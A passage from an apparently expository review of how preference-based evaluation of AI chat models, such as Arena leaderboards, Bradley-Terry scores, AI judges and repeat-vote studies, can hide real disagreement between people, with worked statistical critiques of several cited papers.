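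Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the assumption may be good enough for ranking models. The inclusive objective relies on it more heavily, because it applies the assumption to individual answers to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues came closest to testing that use when they had AI judges choose among three answers, two of them from closely related models. Over many prompts, one related model took votes mostly from the other, contrary to the assumption. Within a single prompt, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges.

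### Several wordings of one idea

Text creates a further difficulty, because people can express the same idea in many ways. Dong and Van Roy, who also helped develop the inclusive objective, were among those who pointed this out in *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The paper's example is a model that guesses a person's favourite pet and can answer "dog", "cat" or "feline". Half of people prefer dogs. The other half prefer cats and don't mind which word the model uses.

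A model that matches people's choices gives "dog" half the time and each cat word a quarter of the time. The score's formula predicts from this that "dog" will beat "cat" two to one. The real vote is even, so the model averages −0.75 on that pair. A model that gives each word a third of the time predicts an even vote and scores higher, averaging −0.69, even though it names cats in two thirds of its answers. With more words for cats, the higher-scoring model would name cats even more often.

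Xu and colleagues worked out the effect of training a model on the inclusive objective when 60 percent of people prefer one idea, which has 10 equivalent wordings, and 40 percent prefer another, which has N. The trained model expresses the majority's idea with probability

15 / (15 + N)

If N is also 10, the result is the correct 60 percent. It drops to 13 percent if the minority's idea has 100 wordings, and to 1.5 percent if it has 1,000. An idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten, so they predicted that this kind of training would push models towards long answers. They did not test that prediction on a real language model.

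Ordinary training on pairwise votes avoids this problem, because extra wordings don't change which idea wins a direct comparison. The problem arises when annotators choose from longer lists. The 2024 paper tested this with one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. They preferred GPT-4's informative answers to GPT-3.5's short ones about 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of tests, but accuracy fell below 50 percent when each list held three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5. The three similar answers split the 70 percent, getting about 23 percent each, so the logit formula ranked the single short answer highest, with 30 percent. Longer lists may be necessary for learning how people differ, but evaluators would have to analyse them with something other than the logit model.

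An evaluator could instead add up a model's probability over all the wordings of an idea before computing the fraction. In the pet example, this gives dogs and cats half each, and the matching model scores as well as any other. But it is hard to decide which texts express the same idea. As *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out, AI-written answers rarely repeat word for word, so merging identical texts would do little. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a less drastic method for reward models, which gives less weight to each answer that has many close neighbours. Neither method would help with a, b and c above, which could be three entirely different ideas.

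### Obstacles with real models

To compute the score, an evaluator needs the probability that a model gives to a text its rival wrote, which a chat window doesn't show. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a benchmark that compared models' probabilities for possible survey answers with people's replies to the World Values Survey, which required direct access to the models' scoring functions. Repeated sampling can replace this access when only a few answers are possible, but not when the answer is an essay. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^−60, which is far too small to estimate by sampling.

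Models that reason before they answer are even harder to score. The probability that such a model gives a particular final answer is an average over every line of reasoning it might follow, and an evaluator can sample only a few of those.

Length also distorts the comparison. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of one half, and a person chooses a 300-token answer over a 100-token one. The model scores about −139 on that vote. A model that gave the two answers equal probability would need 200 votes to reach the same total.

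In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, Li (2026) adjusted for answer length by dividing the logarithm of each answer's probability by its number of tokens. Li then measured how often a model gave the higher score to the preferred answer in RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the preferred answer is known. Among the Qwen2.5 models, agreement with these preferences rose with size and with training to follow instructions.

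This is probably the closest published relative of the inclusive objective, but it loses what made the original distinctive. The adjusted figures are no longer probabilities that sum to one, so Theorem 3 doesn't apply to them. Counting agreements also rewards siding with the majority, so on a question that splits people 58–42, a model does best by always ranking the majority's answer first. Li also defines a version that keeps the size of the gap between the two answers, and warns that rare tokens or extremely improbable texts can dominate its average. Capping the gaps would help and would reduce the number of votes needed for a reliable estimate, which grows with the square of the range.

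The inclusive objective has the same weakness, since a single vote can lower the score without limit. Some chatbot software never selects the least likely tokens, which gives many reasonable answers a probability of exactly zero. Voters also make mistakes. Suppose one in a hundred presses the wrong button when comparing a correct answer with a false one. A model whose fraction for the false answer is one in a hundred then averages −0.06, while a safer model with a fraction of one in a million averages −0.14, so the model that is wrong more often scores higher.

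A squared penalty of (1 − f)² per vote, where f is the model's fraction for the chosen answer, would limit the loss from any one vote to 1. Under the logit model, the maximally inclusive model still scores better, by an expected (q* − q)² on each pair. The safer model would still score worse in the example of the mistaken voters, but only by 0.0001 per vote.

### What researchers have tried

The first experiments used an artificial language with two tokens. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turned the inclusive objective into a training method. The method needs no separate reward model, because the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for an answer.

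In the simplest test, a model initially gave one token 77 percent of the time, while a simulated population preferred that token by two to one. The new method brought the model to 67 percent, matching the population's preference. A simplified version of reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model give that token almost every time. Strengthening the penalty for departing from the starting model only kept it near 77 percent.

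A second test used answers of 64 tokens. The new method again approached the target probabilities, while the simplified standard method moved away from them at every penalty strength. Training several slightly different copies of the model, called an ensemble, sped up learning. Xu and colleagues also used the inclusive score for its original purpose, comparing the trained models head to head, and the ensembles beat the single model by 3 to 5 percent on a ratio of scores. All these experiments used simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model, so they confirm that the method can work under that assumption but don't show whether real people satisfy it.

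Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) pursued the same target, which they called preference matching, with real language models in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They started from an ordinary reward model and aimed for answer probabilities proportional to e^reward. They proved that a developer can reach this target by adding −ln P(answer) to each answer's reward, which encourages variety.

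Applied directly, the method made one model, OPT-1.3B, write gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure on which lower values usually mean more natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues suspect the cause is the number of possible answers. OPT chooses from 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. Even if each meaningless string has a tiny probability, together they can take up most of the total, as the extra words for cats did.

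They then restricted the target to text that resembles natural language. For OPT-1.3B, the divergence between the trained model and the target fell from 1.16 under standard training to 0.68. For the larger Llama-2-7B, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57. But the target came from a reward model, so the models moved closer to an estimate of people's preferences, which may be wrong.

Arumugam and colleagues left practical use of their score to future work. No published comparison of deployed models appears to have used it since.

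## Measurement choices that hide disagreement

Evaluators still rank models by pooled votes, and the ranking depends on whom they recruit, who writes the prompts, what they ask, how they count ties, whether they merge several people's labels into one, how much weight they give each vote and which ranking formula they use. Each choice gives some people's preferences more influence than others'.

### Who votes, and on what

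Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks customers which answers they prefer. Most customers come from well-off families and have no use for information about Pell Grants, an aid program for low-income students, so they vote for answers that omit it, and the chatbot learns to do the same. Most users get slightly better answers, while poorer students lose advice they need to afford college. Family income is an example of what the paper calls hidden context, meaning anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data used to fit the scores.

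Evaluators sometimes remove disagreement directly, by excluding annotators or items. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. One agreed with the other five less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), so the researchers left that person out of their human reference. The annotator may have been careless or may have had different tastes, and an agreement score cannot show which. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that NVIDIA's public release of HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings for training reward models, also excludes items with high disagreement.

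The choice of prompts affects how much disagreement an evaluation finds. Zhang and colleagues restored the missing HelpSteer2 items and also studied MultiPref, another dataset with several annotators per item. Excluding pairs on which nobody felt strongly, annotators disagreed about the better answer in 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39 percent of MultiPref pairs. In a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the disagreements involved an ambiguous prompt, and around two fifths involved the length of the answers. The same annotators would probably disagree much less about answers to arithmetic problems. On Arena, the visitors who vote also write the prompts, so groups that visit often have more influence on both.

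### What the question and the tie button record

Annotators' votes depend on the question they are asked. For one Anthropic dataset, some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these votes and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer higher in 52 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness votes. For a model trained on both sets, the figure was 25 percent, because its data did not include which question each annotator had answered.

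They then trained a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. Ranking answers by the low end of that range cut the figure to 13 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions by about two percentage points. Keeping the disagreement in the scores made the conflict between the two questions visible, even without a record of who had answered which.

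A forced choice between two answers also loses information, because someone who would accept either has to pick one, and that vote looks the same as a firm preference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) recommends considering an alternative in which annotators mark every option they find reasonable.

A tie button helps, but the evaluator must then decide what a tie means. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 to 40 percent of the votes in three Arena datasets were ties. Arena's calculation counts a tie as both a win and a loss, which pulls the two models' scores together. That makes sense if a tie means the models are equally good.

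Tang and colleagues found that draws depended more on the prompt than on the gap between the models' scores, which made little difference. Draws were 37 percent more likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35 percent more likely on those it rated most objective. Ignoring draws when updating the scores improved predictions of later votes by 1 to 3 percent, even though those votes included draws.

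Ties also account for much of the disagreement that evaluators measure. When two of the five annotators who remained in the diffusion study disagreed, 63 percent of the time one had called a tie and the other had made a clear choice. When both made a clear choice, they usually agreed.

### Merging several labels into one

When several people judge the same item, many evaluators keep only the majority's label. Suppose that on every prompt, 60 percent of people prefer model A's answer. Counting each vote separately gives A a win rate of about 60 percent. Counting only the majority's label hides more of the minority's preference as annotators are added. A's win rate rises to 65 percent with three randomly chosen annotators per prompt, 68 percent with five, and 98 percent with 101.

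With few annotators, the majority label can also depend on who happened to take part. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites a project that collected 100 labels per item for selected parts of two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. The new majority differed from the original on 25 percent of items in one dataset and 32 percent in the other. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) concludes that a majority vote is an artifact of the particular annotators when agreement is near chance.

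A reward model trained on merged labels can strongly favor one answer even when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one on merged HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite answers. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn almost as strong a preference when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

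### How group weights can swap two models

Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B in 70 percent of comparisons, and everyone else prefers A in 40 percent. Programmers make up a quarter of users but cast half the votes.

| How the evaluator weights the groups | Programmers | Everyone else | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By votes cast | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| By share of users | 25% | 75% | 47.5% |

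A ranks first under one set of weights and B under the other, although nobody's preferences have changed. On the Elo scale, A goes from 35 points ahead of B to 17 points behind.

Arena's published method does not make this correction. It weights votes by how often each pair of models appears, which balances the models but not the voters. An evaluator can instead set each group's share in advance through recruitment, as the HUMAINE study (described in a later section) did. Someone still has to decide which groups count and whether to weight them by population, by use or equally. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that existing leaderboards, benchmarks and audits cannot give assurances about how well a system works for different user groups.

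### Two groups of annotators, one ranking

A model ranking can stay the same even when annotators disagree about many individual answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared two groups of annotators using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed on half of them, so the expert "majority" often depended on the tie-breaking rule.

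To avoid such rules, Jha focused on 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6 percent of these items, and the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2 percent. Yet both groups ranked the six models identically. Jha found the same pattern in MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5 percent of 246 items but ranked six models identically.

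Across the full MultiPref dataset, the share of opposite winners ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 percent depending on the tie-breaking rule. Four of the five approaches Jha tried, including leaving out split items, produced the same model ranking for experts and crowdworkers. Under the fifth, four models ranked differently between the two groups.

Rankings can hide disagreement because opposite reversals cancel out. Suppose experts give a model 55 wins in 100 comparisons. Crowdworkers reverse nine of those results, turning five wins into losses and four losses into wins. The groups disagree on 9 percent of items, but the model's win rate falls by only one percentage point. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points.

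Whether such shifts change a ranking depends on how close the models' scores are. Jha's top-ranked model led by 11.1 points, but two others were 0.8 points apart and had an estimated 38 percent chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the items and recalculated both rankings, at least one model changed places in 28 percent of draws.

| Models on the leaderboard | Estimated chance that changing annotators moves at least one |
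|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

These estimates assume that a larger set of models would be spread evenly over the same range of win rates and that changing annotators would shift each model's win rate independently. Jha could check the calculation for only six models. Still, matching rankings of a few models with wide gaps between their win rates are weak evidence that two groups agree, and rankings on a long, crowded leaderboard change much more easily. Some of the reversals may also be due to chance, which the next section discusses.

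### What a Bradley-Terry score measures when voters differ

Bradley-Terry gives each model one score, so it has to combine conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average share of votes against the options on the list. Their theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, scores that can vary freely for each option, and a penalty on large scores that ensures a unique solution. Arena doesn't draw pairs evenly, but weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's frequency has much the same effect as drawing pairs evenly when there are many votes.

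The Borda count can put a model first even when most people prefer another. Consider three models:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |

A wins 60 percent of votes against both B and C. B wins 40 percent against A and all the votes against C, so B averages 70 percent and ranks first. The fitted scores predict that A will win about 42 percent of votes against B, but A actually wins 60 percent. If C left the leaderboard, A would move ahead of B, even though C was nobody's favourite.

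B may still be the better choice. If a favourite is worth 1, a second choice s and a last choice 0, B has the higher average value whenever s is more than one third. With three options, using the Borda count means assuming that s is one half for everybody.

Borda count scores an option by its place in each person's ranking, not by how much the person likes it. This usually reduces the influence of strong preferences, such as those of a poor student who needs information about grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extreme preferences more influence could be dangerous in other cases.

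Bradley-Terry ranks options by average satisfaction if, as assumed earlier, people's deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and if small differences between deviations are possible. Without such conditions, no deterministic method can recover the correct order for every population, even from unlimited comparisons.

Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters in the example voted for C over B, B's average would fall from 70 to 40 percent and A would come first. Arena makes this harder by hiding the models' names.

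### How far the top model can fall short

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion. It divides the highest average satisfaction available by the average satisfaction that a voting method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited votes. Their theory puts each person's satisfaction with each option between 0 and 1. Each person votes according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own, in which a number β sets how reliably they choose what they prefer. The results depend on

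K = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below K when there are many options. If each person makes two or more, the same limit applies to any method that has at most a 1/m chance of selecting an option that loses to every other, where m is the number of options. Maximal lotteries achieve a distortion of K. The Borda count, and therefore Bradley-Terry, never has a distortion above K², but its worst case is above K whenever there are three or more options.

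β is about 4.6 if people with the strongest possible preference follow it 99 percent of the time, the assumption behind the two-fifths limit given earlier. K is then 2.34 and K² is 5.5, so the top-ranked model provides at least 18 percent of the best available average satisfaction.

An example close to the one in the proof shows how votes can hide a large difference in average value. Suppose 19 percent of users value model a at 1 and every other model at 0, while the remaining 81 percent value a at 0 and every other model at 0.1. With β at 4.6, the minority chooses a in 99 percent of votes and the majority chooses it in 39 percent, so a wins almost exactly half overall. The models therefore appear equally good, but a's average value is about 0.19 and the others' is about 0.08.

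Gölz and colleagues also proved that distortion can be unlimited if the two options in a comparison are not chosen independently. They saw this as a concern for Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often. Arena's inverse weighting should remove much of the problem in large samples because it restores an even mix of pairs.

Knowing which groups people belong to can help. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that achieves the limit K for every group on a chosen list at once, using one comparison per person. The method can give different groups different answers. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and simulated votes, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that ignored groups.

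All these figures require satisfaction to be comparable between people, so that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's.

### AI judges and whose verdicts they resemble

Many evaluations replace annotators with an AI judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better one. A judge that gives one verdict per item doesn't show how people would have disagreed. It may also declare few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25 percent of single-turn questions. It chose the opposite answer from the human voter 1,102 times, while a method that compared the facts in each answer did so 817 times.

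Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently favoured one response even when people disagreed about which was better. These judgments penalised models for refusing unsafe requests or asking what an unclear prompt meant, although some people preferred those responses.

An AI judge's preferences may also match those of one group of people more than another. Jha tested three open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on MultiPref. All three matched the crowdworkers' preferences more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Reversing the order of the answers had a larger effect, changing the preferred answer on 24 to 45 percent of items.

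Testing an AI judge against pooled human labels can hide its bias toward one group's views. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed the validation test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. Using several judges may not help, because they can share the same bias. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight untrained AI judges matched human preferences less often than one small judge trained on human votes.

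Pooling can even make judges look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studies ratings of computer code and the text that describes it. Earlier studies compared a judge with the median rating of a panel, but compared the panel's members with one another. A median is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks. The paper gives people the same advantage by comparing each person with the median of the others. With this comparison, the best judges from the original studies did worse overall than people on all three benchmarks.

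The judges still appeared to do better on some disputed items, but so did a person whom He and colleagues put in the judge's place on disputed code summaries. Choosing items on which the panel disagreed had lowered the panel's own agreement.

Leaving out items that annotators disagree on can also make a judge look more accurate. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with the most common rating from five annotators. The judge matched that rating 63 percent of the time when all five annotators agreed, but 34 percent of the time when only two did.

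### Training judges to predict a split

Instead of naming a winner, a judge could estimate what share of people would choose each answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to do this. They compared two ways of spending 50,000 labels. One used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and taught the judge to state the observed share. The other used 50,000 prompts with one label each and rewarded the judge by

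1 − (p − y)²

where p is its stated probability that answer B wins, and y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 otherwise. If 70 percent of voters prefer B, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 1 earns only 0.70. The judge can therefore learn to report the split without ever seeing two votes on the same prompt.

The second method worked better. On 1,000 test prompts with ten labels each, its mean squared error with the Gemma model was 0.076, compared with 0.097 for the ten-label method and 0.107 for the best result without any training or adjustment. Much of the improvement didn't require training, since rescaling the untrained model's confidence alone reduced the error to 0.084. An error of 0.076 still means the judge typically missed the observed share by about 28 percentage points, although some of that comes from chance variation in the ten labels.

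Li and colleagues generated the labels by having Gemini 2.5 Flash vote as randomly chosen personas instead of collecting votes from people, so the judges learned one AI model's picture of human disagreement. In a separate test on human labels, the Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three annotators 73 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4. That test did not measure whether the Gemma judge could predict how people split.

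Lyu and colleagues used real individual ratings from 14 benchmarks and trained a small correction to the judge's calculations at one layer, without changing the judge's own parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings fell from 0.565 to 0.352, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and about 0.83 means no overlap. Adjusting only the judge's output probabilities reduced the distance to 0.377, which is nearly nine tenths of that improvement.

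Even an accurate prediction of a 60–40 split does not identify the people in the minority. The same 40 percent might dissent on every prompt, or different people might dissent each time. Distinguishing these cases requires several votes from each person and a record of who cast them.

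## Telling real differences between people from noise

The case against evaluating AI for an average user depends on people differing in lasting ways, and a split vote does not show that they do. A 60–40 vote for answer A over answer B can come from people who each pick A six times in ten, or from two groups, one that always picks A and a smaller one that always picks B. Giving everyone A does little harm in the first case, but in the second, four people in ten get an answer they would reject every time.

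A 60–40 split between two answers can arise because everyone wavers, choosing the first answer 60 percent of the time, or because 60 percent of people always choose the first and the rest always choose the second. Asking each person twice distinguishes these cases, because waverers contradict themselves 48 percent of the time and people with fixed preferences never do. Comparing the votes of different people does not, because two randomly chosen people disagree 48 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) in both cases.

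A third possibility is that only 20 percent of people care, all of them prefer A, and the other 80 percent pick at random because they have to choose. A would still get about 60 percent of the votes.

| Population | Two different people disagree | The same person disagrees when asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, picking A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% |
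| 20% always pick A, 80% pick at random | 48% | 40% |

### What repeat votes reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general rule behind this table. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and let m be the average vote that one person would give if asked the same question many times. Let τ be the variance of m across people, which measures lasting disagreement. Then

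(disagreement between different people) − (disagreement between one person's two votes) = τ/2

In the table, τ is 0 for the waverers, 0.96 for the two camps and 0.16 for the mostly indifferent population. Single anonymous votes reveal only the average of m, which is 0.2 in all three populations, so τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. Collecting more of these votes does not narrow that range.

Repeat votes can be used to estimate τ but not how many people are indifferent, because someone who wavers between two answers they care about can produce the same repeat votes as someone who often has no preference and guesses. Saravanan and colleagues show that adding a "no preference" option makes it possible to estimate how many people are indifferent.

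The rule assumes that a person's second vote is independent of the first. People who remember their first vote and repeat it will seem to have firmer preferences than they do. Even when two annotators disagree consistently, they may not have different values, because one may have taken the instructions to be about accuracy and the other about tone.

Few studies have people judge the same chatbot answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that drew on their personal histories with answers that did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

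| Original choice | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

People would repeat their own choices 68 percent of the time if everyone picked their usual favourite 80 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The test cannot measure τ, because participants judged answers to their own questions and no two people saw the same pair. But two people choosing between two answers disagree at most half the time on average, so if people generally contradict themselves 32 percent of the time, lasting differences can add at most 18 percentage points to the disagreement between people. This limit is rough because the test had only ten participants.

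When annotators waver this much, it can also look like a difference between groups. In Jha's study, described in the previous section, experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2 percent of the items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. If all four annotators had shared the same favourite on every item and picked it 80 percent of the time, they would have split this way on about 11 percent of those items.

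### Getting more from anonymous votes

Stronger assumptions make it possible to learn more from single votes. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assumed that a population consists of exactly two groups and that votes within each group follow the Bradley-Terry model. They proved that, with unlimited data, pooled votes on five or more options almost always determine both groups' scores. This result is an exception to the earlier statement that pairwise votes cannot identify a mixed population's preferences.

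Five options are needed because four give fewer win rates than there are unknowns. Five options form ten pairs, so the votes give ten win rates. There are nine unknowns, which are four relative scores for each of the two groups and the size of one group. Four options give only six win rates for seven unknowns. The proof doesn't establish how many votes would be enough in practice, and real populations may not divide into two groups.

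Fradkin and colleagues also make an assumption about how people vary. Their statistical model assumes that tastes for features such as length and tables follow bell curves across users, and that a separate random term affects each vote. It estimates the width of those curves from the pooled votes. They then simulated choosing among answers from ten AI models. When the choice was based on the prompt and the average user's tastes, the chosen answer was predicted to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 54 percent of comparisons. Adding the individual user's tastes raised this to 65 percent.

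That difference suggests that tastes matter a great deal, but it depends on the shapes assumed for tastes and noise. If either shape is wrong, the calculation could count some wavering as taste, or the reverse. Repeat votes would test this directly.

### Separate rankings for 115 Arena users

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used data that link each person's votes. From a public set of Arena conversations with 13,383 users, they selected the 115 who had voted in at least 25 battles. They ranked up to 20 models for each user, leaving out models the user had never judged, and calculated how closely each ranking correlated with the one based on everyone's votes. A correlation of 1 would mean the order was identical, and 0 would mean there was no relationship.

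| Method | Average correlation with the overall ranking | Range across users |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.43 | −0.32 to 0.90 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.04 | −0.55 to 0.75 |

The paper concluded that many users have "fundamentally different model preferences" and that the overall ranking is misleading for choosing a model. But each personal ranking rests on very few votes. Users averaged about 59 queries, each a battle between two models, which works out to about six battles per model. With so few battles, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.2, so a model that a user really prefers half the time could easily win 30 or 70 percent of its battles. A user with only 25 battles has two or three per model.

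Noise of this size produces low correlations even if all users have identical tastes. Let s be the standard deviation of the models' true win rates and e the standard error of one user's estimates. The expected correlation between that user's win rates and the true ones is then roughly

s / √(s² + e²)

| Spread of the models' true win rates (s) | Correlation with 59 battles | Correlation with 25 battles |
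|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 15 percentage points | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 20 percentage points | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The reported Elo correlation of 0.43 is well within this range. If the 20 models differed widely in quality, noise alone would leave a higher correlation, so 0.43 would be some evidence of real differences between users. The formula is only approximate because it ignores ties and chance differences in which rivals each model faced.

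The Bradley-Terry figure is harder to interpret as a fact about taste. Both methods used the same votes from the same people, so a difference between their results cannot reflect a difference in what those people like. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it is also more sensitive to having few votes. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per battle, which limits the effect of a short run of luck. Bradley-Terry has no such limit, and the best-fitting score for a model that wins all its battles is infinite. With three battles per model, a quarter of evenly matched models would win or lose all of them by chance.

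A user's battles may also fail to link all the models. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that the scores are determined only if a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other. Otherwise, the relative order of models from different unconnected groups is arbitrary. Even so, it is surprising that noise would push the average almost to zero when Elo gives 0.43 on the same votes. The fitting procedure may have failed for many users.

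The paper gives a narrow 95 percent confidence interval for the average Elo correlation, from 0.39 to 0.48. The interval's width reflects how precisely the study estimated the average across users, but it does not measure how much of each user's ranking is due to chance.

A split-half test would address that. An evaluator would randomly divide each user's votes into two halves, rank the models from each half, and see how well the two rankings match. Noise makes even a person with perfectly stable tastes look inconsistent. With 59 battles and a true spread of 10 points, the two halves would correlate at only about 0.11. The evaluator would therefore also compare each half with a half of another user's votes. If halves from the same user match no better than halves from different users, the data give no evidence of personal taste.

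*LLMAdBench* used a split-half test on people's preferences about where advertisements should appear in a chatbot's answer. The halves agreed almost perfectly, at 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they were not. Because these figures are for rankings that pool everyone's votes, they show that the average ranking is stable but not whether any individual's ranking is stable.

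Another check is to shuffle the votes among users while keeping the number of times each user judged each pair of models. Shuffling removes differences in taste between users, so if the shuffled votes also produced correlations near 0.43 and 0.04, the original figures would not be evidence that tastes differ. Gârbacea and colleagues report neither check, although they could have run both on the data they used.

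They also trained a program to predict each user's model scores from the topics and writing style of that user's prompts. On 18 users held back from training, its average error was lower than that of a simple average, by 35 percent for Elo scores and 12 percent for Bradley-Terry scores. Success on new users would be hard to explain by noise alone. But they chose the program's design by its error on those same 18 users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on other users.

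Reliable personal rankings of this many models would take far more votes. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points takes about 100 battles per model, or 1,000 per user for 20 models, but the most active of the 115 users had entered 380 queries.

### Votes that cancel out

Moondra and colleagues looked for differences between groups instead. They analysed 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They first counted how many decisive votes cancel out because an opposite vote on the same pair of models offsets them. The share is nearly two thirds in the paper's abstract and 72.28 percent in its main text. They take this as a sign that the global ranking fails to represent voters.

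The same figure would arise if everyone had the same preferences but voted inconsistently. Suppose every person picks the better model of each pair 64 percent of the time. Of every 100 votes on a pair, 36 go to the weaker model and offset 36 of the votes for the better one, so 72 votes cancel even though people have no lasting disagreement. Arena also pairs similar models, which makes close results and cancelled votes more common.

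This shared wavering could also explain why the paper found that the global ranking gives the winner at least a 70 percent chance in only about one vote in ten. If the true odds are 64 to 36, a perfect forecaster would never give either model a 70 percent chance.

The paper's claim that the top 50 models are nearly tied also relies on a miscalculated win probability. As the first section showed, its figure of 0.53 for a 50-point gap is too low because the conversion uses powers of e (about 2.72) instead of powers of 10. The same conversion gives 0.73 for a 400-point gap, although the paper correctly equates that gap with odds of 10 to 1, or 0.91. In the ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted themselves, first and fiftieth place are 268 points apart. That implies a win probability of 0.66 by their conversion and 0.82 by the standard one, so these models are not close to equal.

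### What the language rankings show

The paper's main evidence is that model rankings differ by language. Moondra and colleagues grouped votes by the language of the prompt, by language family, by task, and by combinations of these, and fitted a separate ranking for each group with at least 50 votes. The top five models in the global ranking moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the language-family rankings. Grok-4, third overall, ranked last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

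The gap between the highest and lowest scores was also much larger in the language rankings. Moondra and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that the voters in a group agree. As a control, they fitted rankings to random groups of votes, and those rankings had much smaller gaps.

A random-group control is the right kind of check, but the paper does not give the sizes of the random groups. Size matters because fifty votes spread over 52 models is only about two battles per model, so many models will win or lose every battle by chance and receive extreme scores. A large random group would have a small gap even if language made no difference. Groups based on task alone, which pool votes from many languages, behaved much like the global ranking, as they would if group size explained the gaps.

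According to the abstract, grouping by language increases the gap by two orders of magnitude. The global ranking spans 277 points, so a hundredfold increase would make the gap 27,700 points. On the Elo scale, that means odds of about 10^69 to 1 that the top model beats the bottom one. No group of voters is that consistent, so the figure more likely comes from scores that grew without limit because there were too few votes to constrain them.

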